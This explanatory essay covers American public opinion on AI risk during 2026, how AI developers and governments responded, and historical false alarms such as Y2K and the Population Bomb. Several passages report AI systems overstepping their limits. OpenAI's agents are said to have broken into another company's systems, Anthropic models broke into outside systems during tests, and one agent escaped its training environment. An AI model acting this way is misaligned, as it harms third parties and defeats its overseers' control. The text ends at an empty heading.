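By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI had become an election issue, but a minor one. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In exit polls, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, the lowest share for any of five issues and far below corruption (90 percent) and the cost of living (89 percent) (Bolt, *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning*, 2026). Asked to name the single most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News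 exit poll results, 2026).

The figures of 6, 35 and 56 percent come from different questions, so they don't establish a ninefold rise in five months. Voters in June could name only two issues, adults in October could name many, and voters in the exit poll rated how much AI mattered without ranking it against anything else. AI's rank among issues is a better guide, and AI came last of the five in both October and November. Its salience may well have risen since June, but these polls can't show by how much.

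Much of the interest was in data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters, nationally and in every closely fought Senate race, opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue mattered less to them than party.

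When Quinnipiac asked opponents of data centres in March for their reasons, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Those were the only reasons on the list, so the answers don't show how many people also objected to AI itself. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address." Nuclear reactors have always had neighbours who could object to them, and data centres now give AI such neighbours too. But neighbours can block a data centre without making any model safer, because the company can train the same model at another site.

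### Why concern does not become a priority

Party loyalty explains less of the public's response to AI danger than of its response to climate change. In Politico's poll, 61 percent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 72 percent of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The gap is wider on some other questions. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats but half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The gap may grow now that Trump has called the warnings a hoax. Although many people in both parties are worried about AI, it ranks low as an issue.

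Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. Attitudes toward jobs fit his explanation. In March, 70 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

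Everyday experience with AI may also draw people's attention to the wrong faults. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios, based on real incidents, about an imaginary chatbot. Participants were widely aware of faults in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed faults that come from how a company gathers its data or decides to release a product. Users get constant feedback about wrong answers and almost none about what developers do before release. The scenarios did not involve catastrophes, but a catastrophic failure could begin with the decisions that users don't see.

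Another explanation is Caplan's argument that voters can hold comfortable false beliefs with little harm to themselves. A mistaken opinion about AI does a voter as little harm as one about the climate, and she loses nothing by ignoring the subject. A shareholder in a chip company has a slightly stronger reason to dismiss the danger, because she makes money from her shares and her opinion has no effect on the risk.

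The same reasoning applies to many of the people who build AI. Suppose an engineer's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. At $14.2 million per statistical life, avoiding the extra risk to her own life is worth about $14, a trivial amount compared with her salary. Across 8.2 billion people, the same risk amounts to about 8,200 expected deaths. Only a few executives and politicians make decisions that noticeably change their own chance of survival, and a reckless one might accept the risk for wealth or power.

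This argument explains why a person loses little by being wrong about AI, but not which way people will err. An ordinary voter loses as little by being alarmed as by being complacent. Most people tell pollsters they are worried, even though believing AI is safe would be more comfortable. The argument also doesn't explain the June poll, because naming AI as a top issue would have had no more consequence for a respondent than calling extinction likely. It also depends on people thinking mainly of themselves. An engineer who takes the 8,200 strangers into account has a good reason to resign, and at least one Anthropic researcher has resigned.

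Caplan's argument may be more useful as a reason for caution about the polls themselves, since an answer has no consequences for the person giving it either. Some of the people who call extinction likely may be expressing dislike of AI companies, like the Pizzagate believers Pinker describes, who were expressing dislike of someone else. Seventy-four percent of Americans trust the leaders of AI companies little or not at all.

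### Misjudging a process that doubles

People may also see that AI is improving but misjudge how quickly. In late March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues ran three experiments on how Americans understood the spread of Covid-19. In the first, participants tended to think that cases were rising by a steady amount each day, when they were multiplying. Conservatives made this mistake more than liberals. In the other two, participants who were told how to avoid the mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more willing to support social distancing.

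The same mistake would matter for AI if its abilities grew by doubling. Suppose the longest task an AI system can reliably finish has just grown, in four months, from one that would take a person half an hour to one that would take an hour. One observer expects the length to grow by another half-hour every four months, while a second expects it to keep doubling.

| Months from now | Steady addition | Continued doubling |
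|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 2.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 4 hours | 64 hours |

After four months the two forecasts differ by only half an hour, so it would be hard to tell which was right. After two years, the system in one forecast can do half a day's work, while the system in the doubling forecast can do more than a week and a half of work. If the doubling is real, someone who waits for clear evidence of it will lose much of the time available to prepare.

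But a trend can also end. If the doubling in this example continued for five years, the system could finish a task that would take a person about 16 working years. The doubling could also stop long before then if developers run out of data, money or computing power. Covid-19 cases stopped doubling when people stayed at home, and extending the early curve would soon have predicted more infections than there are people. A system that can finish longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous.

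Some evidence suggests that the public has underestimated AI's pace. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 51 percent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8 percent said it was developing more slowly. This could help explain why people give AI danger low priority, since those who expect it to arrive late can reasonably deal with the cost of living first. It can't explain why someone who calls extinction likely would still give it low priority, unless they also thought it was far off.

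### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while artificial smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and kept writing, only 10 percent did. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in 38 percent of the groups. If each participant had been as likely to act as a person alone, that figure would have been 98 percent. People who didn't report the smoke had often decided that it was steam or something else harmless.

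Each person looked to the others to see whether there was an emergency and saw people trying to look calm. This is a form of pluralistic ignorance, like the mistaken belief that most other people don't care about the climate.

Yudkowsky used the experiment in a 2017 essay arguing that there is "no fire alarm" for advanced AI. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, he points out, since alarms often go off for no reason. An alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky expected no event to do the same for AI. After each advance, respectable people would still be able to say that dangerous AI was decades away, and anyone who waited for general agreement would act too late.

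The warnings about AI in the summer of 2026 had some of the effects of an alarm. Most Americans heard them. In all six countries in Politico's poll, people tended to think that AI company employees who said the technology could kill everyone believed it and were not just promoting their products. After the heads of the leading companies had called for caution, ordinary people could do the same with little risk of embarrassment.

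But people also agree that a fire alarm means they should leave the building. In September there was no such agreement about AI. Some prominent people urged a slowdown, while others, including Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed or played down the danger. Expectations of harm hardly changed, and in November voters still ranked AI below their other concerns. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, we would expect a larger change.

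The smoke in the experiment was harmless and nobody who ignored it got hurt, so Yudkowsky's argument does not show that those who stayed calm were wrong. A shared alarm is also possible for a new danger. The ozone hole came close to being one because scientists could measure it, but no comparable instrument measures how close an AI system is to causing a catastrophe.

### Whether argument moves newcomers

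If neither news nor growing experience of AI changes people's minds much, a direct argument might. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then challenged him with questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought before and after.

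About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. The median overstates the effect, because it rose from the range centred on 50 percent to the one centred on 70.

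| How much attendees had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and may mean nothing. The newcomers had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 percent of attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

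Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after hearing the speaker. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. There was no comparison group, such as people who heard a speaker argue that the danger is exaggerated. Such a talk might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. Attendees answered the second survey straight after the event, so the results don't show whether the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

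Even a lasting change of belief might do little to make AI a higher priority for voters. If an argument persuaded another 10 percent of American voters that extinction was likely, and they then ranked issues like the voters in The Argument's poll who already thought so, the share placing AI among their top two issues would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

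## How AI developers and governments act on their own warnings

Most voters can do little about AI alone, but its developers can do a great deal, and several of them warned about it early. In February 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he helped found OpenAI. Elon Musk, another founder, called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" in 2017 and started a rival developer, xAI, in 2023. Also in 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes all three men in arguing for a worldwide halt.

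Some critics think such warnings are advertising for a powerful product. Anthropic has also warned investors, in its share prospectus, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

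### Why a company might not stop alone

The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the heads of the leading AI companies tell him in private, "I wish I could stop". He recalls one of them saying that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). In February 2026, Russell said they carry on because a company that stopped would lose its place to competitors, and its investors would remove the chief executive (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Nobody can check these private conversations, and Dario Amodei is the only executive Russell names.

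AI developers face a collective action problem. If five developers together create a 10 percent chance of extinction and one stops, the others hire its staff and take over its customers, so the risk falls only a little.

| Who stops | Chance of extinction | Cost to each developer that stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | None |
| One developer | 9.5% | Its whole business |
| All five | 1% | Its whole business |

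At $14.2 million per statistical life, cutting one person's risk of death by half a percentage point is worth $71,000. A billionaire might pay far more than that for the same reduction, but probably wouldn't give up a company worth $1.5 trillion for it. Each of the five can reason this way, and all of them continue.

The example works only for a developer who ignores the risk to other people. Half a percentage point of risk to 8.2 billion people is 41 million expected deaths. Giving up a $1.5 trillion company to prevent them would cost about $37,000 per death, not much more than Baltimore's fire department paid per death prevented when it handed out smoke alarms. A developer who cared about strangers would therefore stop even if no rival did.

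Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for continuing. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by setting an example that others have to match. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If Anthropic's departure would raise the risk from 10 to 10.5 percent, staying in business would prevent 41 million expected deaths. The decision therefore depends on whether the company adds or removes half a percentage point of risk, which nobody can measure. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

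Russell's account implies that company heads would welcome a halt that covered everyone. Amodei has not clearly said that he would. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes it can be safe. Only the first reason concerns competition. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties.

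### Beliefs that allow the work to continue

Amodei's belief that Anthropic reduces the risk also lets him keep running the company. The belief could still be true, but people tend to test beliefs less strictly when they are convenient.

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited living scientists, put the chance that AI turns out catastrophic at 20 percent. In an essay that August, he wrote that he had come across the arguments about this risk years earlier but had not taken them seriously, and that researchers want to feel good about their work. It is painful to conclude that a career spent on something useful may have helped to create a danger.

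Bengio's account is one man's memory of his own motives. He also had an ordinary reason to change his mind, since ChatGPT convinced him that AI was advancing faster than he had expected. But his explanation fits many researchers better than Caplan's theory that people hold false beliefs when doing so causes them little personal harm. A researcher who decides that AI is dangerous may have to give up a salary, colleagues and a source of pride, which is much more than most people give up when they change their minds about trade policy.

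Several heads of AI companies publicly state that AI is dangerous and conclude that careful people like themselves should be in charge. The simplest form of motivated belief would be to deny the danger, as Exxon's chief executives did when they cast doubt on climate science. The company heads' conclusion is also comfortable for them, and it is harder to disprove than denial, because any accident at a rival company seems to confirm it.

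### How people get used to warning signs

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed to contain hot gas on a cold morning. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, they studied the damage, decided the remaining safety margin was large enough, and saw the next shuttle return safely. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but managers overruled them.

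In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. She found that the managers who approved the shuttle launch had followed the procedures for accepting a risk, rather than knowingly breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Following those procedures made it hard for them to see how much risk they had accepted.

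A run of successes is often weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had a 2 percent chance of disaster, the chance that all 24 would return safely was still 62 percent.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He argued that companies were giving AI agents more freedom and less human oversight because earlier shortcuts had not led to a disaster. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar argument and expected AI to have its own Challenger disaster. Within months OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outsiders. This fits Vaughan's account, but people notice warnings more once an accident has proved them right, and the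 report gives no count of the warnings that no accident followed.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Russell's account predicts such a change, since a company that stops alone can fall behind its competitors. Yet Anthropic held back a powerful model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later said that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the company on the software blog techtrenches.dev. Anthropic therefore weakened its promise but still accepted the kind of competitive setback that the promise had been meant to impose.

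In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An analysis from Fudan University points out that the proposed pause depended on American and Chinese developers stopping together, with checks that each had done so. A sceptical blog called the proposal "a pledge that never has to be kept". Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to require safety tests (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. No developer slowed down in response to these statements.

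In July, the month of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers, including Amodei and several chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics replied that the signatories wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. That was a fair criticism of the most senior signatories. But a junior engineer who resigns is easy to replace, so signing a joint letter may be the most useful thing she can do.

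Companies began to give up development time in August. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, paused some riskier training for several weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI progress. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek safety coordination with China. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI then matched the promise. Mowshowitz says that neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

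Later that month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its closed training environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model due for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in tests. Shelving the model was among the costliest steps of the year because it meant lost sales, but it was also in the company's interest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, pointed out that developers face huge liability claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

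### A six-week delay

*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next major model from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and be more confident that it would behave as intended. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models.

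Outsiders can't confirm either step. The sceptical blog notes that nobody else saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. But the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, so it probably did postpone something. Smaller experiments continued, which will recover part of the lost time. Amodei writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay used up half of that lead.

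Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes what Amodei wants the law to require of every leading developer. The difference between those requirements and what Anthropic does alone is the best evidence that competition holds the company back.

| Subject | Law he proposes for all | What Anthropic does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | 60 to 90 days, and longer if an agency decides | 14 days |
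| Power to block unsafe training | A regulator | Anthropic |
| Status | Compulsory | An experiment that it can end |

A company would ask for a longer wait only if it saw some use in waiting or expected its rivals to suffer more. The proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so Anthropic would bear much of the burden. But Amodei leaves the exact boundary to a regulator, so small companies can't yet tell whether the law would cover them.

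Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. This is also a sacrifice, since those people would otherwise be improving its products.

Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed that all developers agree on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also argue that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, but UA.News reports that developers calculate this in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare.

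Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, considers Anthropic's steps right but far too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress. He wants the United States to pause first, as a signal to China, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.

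### Thin evidence and late action

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of scientists led by Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, but good evidence about its dangers takes time to collect. A government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless and are hard to remove. If it waits for proof, people may suffer serious harm before it acts.

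The two mistakes are not equally easy to correct. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, however slowly, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied it. But a rule that blocks a useful medical system also causes deaths, and nobody can identify the people who would have lived without it. The choice is easiest for measures that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report accidents or admit inspectors. These measures impose little burden compared with stopping development, and they help a government decide whether stronger rules are worthwhile.

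President Trump refused new restraints on AI in September. He said the warnings were about "things that won't happen" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*).

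Trump's best argument against a slowdown is that China could catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most, and Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. China's foreign ministry also criticised "fearmongering" about AI, so China might not join a slowdown. This is a reason to avoid a long halt by one country, but a two-week safety test would use up only a small part of a six-month lead. Trump's government also agreed that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

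His appeal to existing law is weaker because criminal penalties and lawsuits mostly come after the harm. Wiener made the same objection about catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. DuPont came close when it backed a freeze on CFCs, though it had substitutes to sell. Sacks accuses Anthropic of similar self-interest, saying it wants rules that would hold back newer rivals. He may be partly right about the motive, but CFCs were damaging the ozone layer even though DuPont stood to gain from a freeze.

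Sacks also told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. A single company can slow down without permission, but competitors who agreed to do so together might break antitrust laws. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

### A voluntary accord and some binding laws

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a standard way of testing. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it.

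The accord could still be useful if auditors find problems and boards act on them. But each company chooses its own auditor and faces no penalty for ignoring problems the auditor finds. Japan's nuclear companies also preferred voluntary measures before Fukushima.

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide sales. But it has postponed its rules for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, until late 2027 and 2028.

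New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A repeated violation can bring a fine of $3 million. For a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times as much. New York's fine is too small to deter such a company by itself, though public reports may embarrass it. California has a similar law, and according to Lawfare, both states exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

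Illinois acted on a more familiar harm in 2025, when it banned companies from offering therapy by AI. Legislators could picture the victims of bad therapy, and the ban did not threaten the development of more capable models.

### Neglect or a late response

The developers knew about the danger. Altman described it 11 years before OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and Anthropic's founders started their company to address it. But most of the steps that required sacrifice came after the July break-in, much as homeowners buy insurance after a flood. Anthropic's delay of Mythos is an important exception, because it came before the break-in and earned the company little public credit at the time.

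The companies' behavior in 2026 is better described as a late response than as neglect, but the response is small given their own estimates of the risk. If a six-week delay cost Anthropic 1 percent of its value, it would lose $15 billion. At Jones's value of $10 million per American life, the delay would be worth that cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 230,000. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10 percent or more should be willing to wait much longer, provided that waiting makes the model safer and a less careful rival does not take the lead.

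The charge of neglect fits the US federal government better. In early December 2026, no federal law required a developer to show that its most capable model was safe before training or releasing it. A sceptic can reasonably oppose a halt, which would cost a great deal and might help China. Leaving inspections and incident reports voluntary is much harder to justify when several of the companies concerned have asked for binding rules. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

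## Alarms that proved false, and the case that AI is one of them

President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "things that won't happen", and many earlier warnings about technology and the environment did not come true. Whether it makes sense to ignore alarms that are mostly false depends on what it costs to respond. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real, nobody can tell in advance which one, and a precaution could prevent the $100 billion of damage it would cause. If each precaution costs $1 billion, responding to all 20 alarms costs $20 billion, much less than the damage prevented. If each costs $10 billion, the total is $200 billion, and it would be cheaper to ignore every alarm.

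### The famines that did not come

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade. Farmers were already planting new high-yield wheat when the book came out, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

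Fear of overpopulation itself caused harm. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, the government sterilised more than eight million people in one year, many of them under pressure or by force. Ehrlich's book was one of many influences on that policy.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered Ehrlich a bet on the price of $200 worth of each of five metals, which Ehrlich and two colleagues chose. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price had risen after ten years, and Ehrlich would pay if it had fallen. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

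Simon was partly lucky. Economists later tested the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The price of tungsten is also a poor measure of hunger. Ehrlich's famine forecast failed because he underestimated how much farmers and governments could do in response.

### A pause in gene splicing

The biologists who warned about gene splicing in the 1970s had a specific fear that escaped bacteria might spread cancer. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had worried colleagues with his plan to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. In 1974 Berg and others asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments.

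About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most work on recombinant DNA, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged more dangerous. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned the plan into rules for the research it funded. Tests then showed that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself, and the agency relaxed its rules. By 1982 Americans could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Nobody has linked the early experiments to any outbreak of disease.

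The danger was much smaller than Berg's colleagues had feared, but the precaution still looks reasonable. It delayed some experiments for less than a year, and scientists used the rules that followed to find out whether such rules were needed. These scientists also had an easier task than AI developers have now, because few of them had investors to satisfy.

### The year-2000 fault

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. People feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting old code. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion.

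Little went wrong, and no country lost its power grid or its banks. The Pentagon lost data from some spy satellites for a few hours. A computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

Many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, while programmers replied that nothing broke because they had fixed the problem. This is the preparedness paradox, in which a danger that people averted by preparing looks imaginary afterwards. But someone who had wasted the money could give the same reply. A better test is to see what happened in places that prepared less.

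| If the fault was | Countries that spent much | Countries that spent little |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Few failures | Few failures |
| Serious, and each country had to repair its own systems | Few failures | Many failures |
| Serious, but repairs spread through shared software | Few failures | Few failures |

Italy and Russia had done much less than the United States to prepare for the Y2K bug. American officials worried about both countries, but neither had serious trouble. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that many American schools and small businesses had also done little and had few problems. He also noted that many computers had to handle dates in 2000 before the year began, for example in financial plans, and that few failed.

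This evidence rules out a serious fault that every country had to repair alone, but countries could have shared repairs. An Italian bank that used American software, for example, could get the corrected version from its supplier. Countries that spent little also tended to depend less on computers. Most likely, the fault was real and the most important systems needed repair in advance, but organisations could have fixed many of the others more cheaply after they failed.

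### How often alarms are false

Three famous cases can't show how often alarms are false. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 environmental and health cases that someone had called a false alarm for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency. They found the cases by interviewing experts and searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation". They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist.

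Only four of the 88 cases passed: the US swine flu programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest failed for other reasons, such as no regulator having acted.

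Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their count can't support so broad a claim. Without the unsettled cases and those that failed for other reasons, roughly 29 real risks and four false alarms remain, so about one in eight was false. Their definition also excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although British vaccination rates fell. Nor would it count a very expensive rule against a tiny but real risk as a false alarm. However, critics of regulation supplied many of the examples, so the list should overrepresent false alarms. The review shows that many of the critics' examples were poor, but it does not measure how often precaution goes wrong.

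According to a Cambridge Network commentary on the agency's report, critics call precaution a blunt instrument for bludgeoning new technologies to death. Food irradiation is a modest example of what worries them. People who caught food poisoning because this safe process was not in use had no way of knowing that a regulator's caution had contributed.

The swine flu programme shows that a false alarm can follow from good reasoning. Twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill with a new strain and one died. As far as officials knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so a programme that could halve such a loss was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was above 7 percent. The epidemic never came, and the response led to some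 deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. That would have avoided those deaths, but officials thought distributing the vaccine would then take too long.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed sceptical argument about AI accepts that it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades, because companies have to build products with each new method, customers have to adopt them, and workplaces and laws have to change. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed some 20 years of development because engineers had to test each stage on real roads. If most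 of AI's progress is like Waymo's, people will have time to find faults and correct them.

A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but a hacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept this in their newsletter and say their answer to misuse rests on a separate argument. They want governments to make society more resilient, so that attacks do less damage, rather than restrict what AI companies can release. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas rival countries can match the best AI models within months. They are more favourable to testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

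Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is more vulnerable to the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, which would make progress more like AlphaZero's. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Anthropic's chief executive gives this as a reason to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay, which *At a glance* lists among their most important, argues from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are weak evidence for a forecast that covers decades. Narayanan thinks the extreme outcomes are unlikely to come soon, but in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* he calls threats to humanity's existence and the end of human labour "valid things to worry about".

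### Pinker's objections

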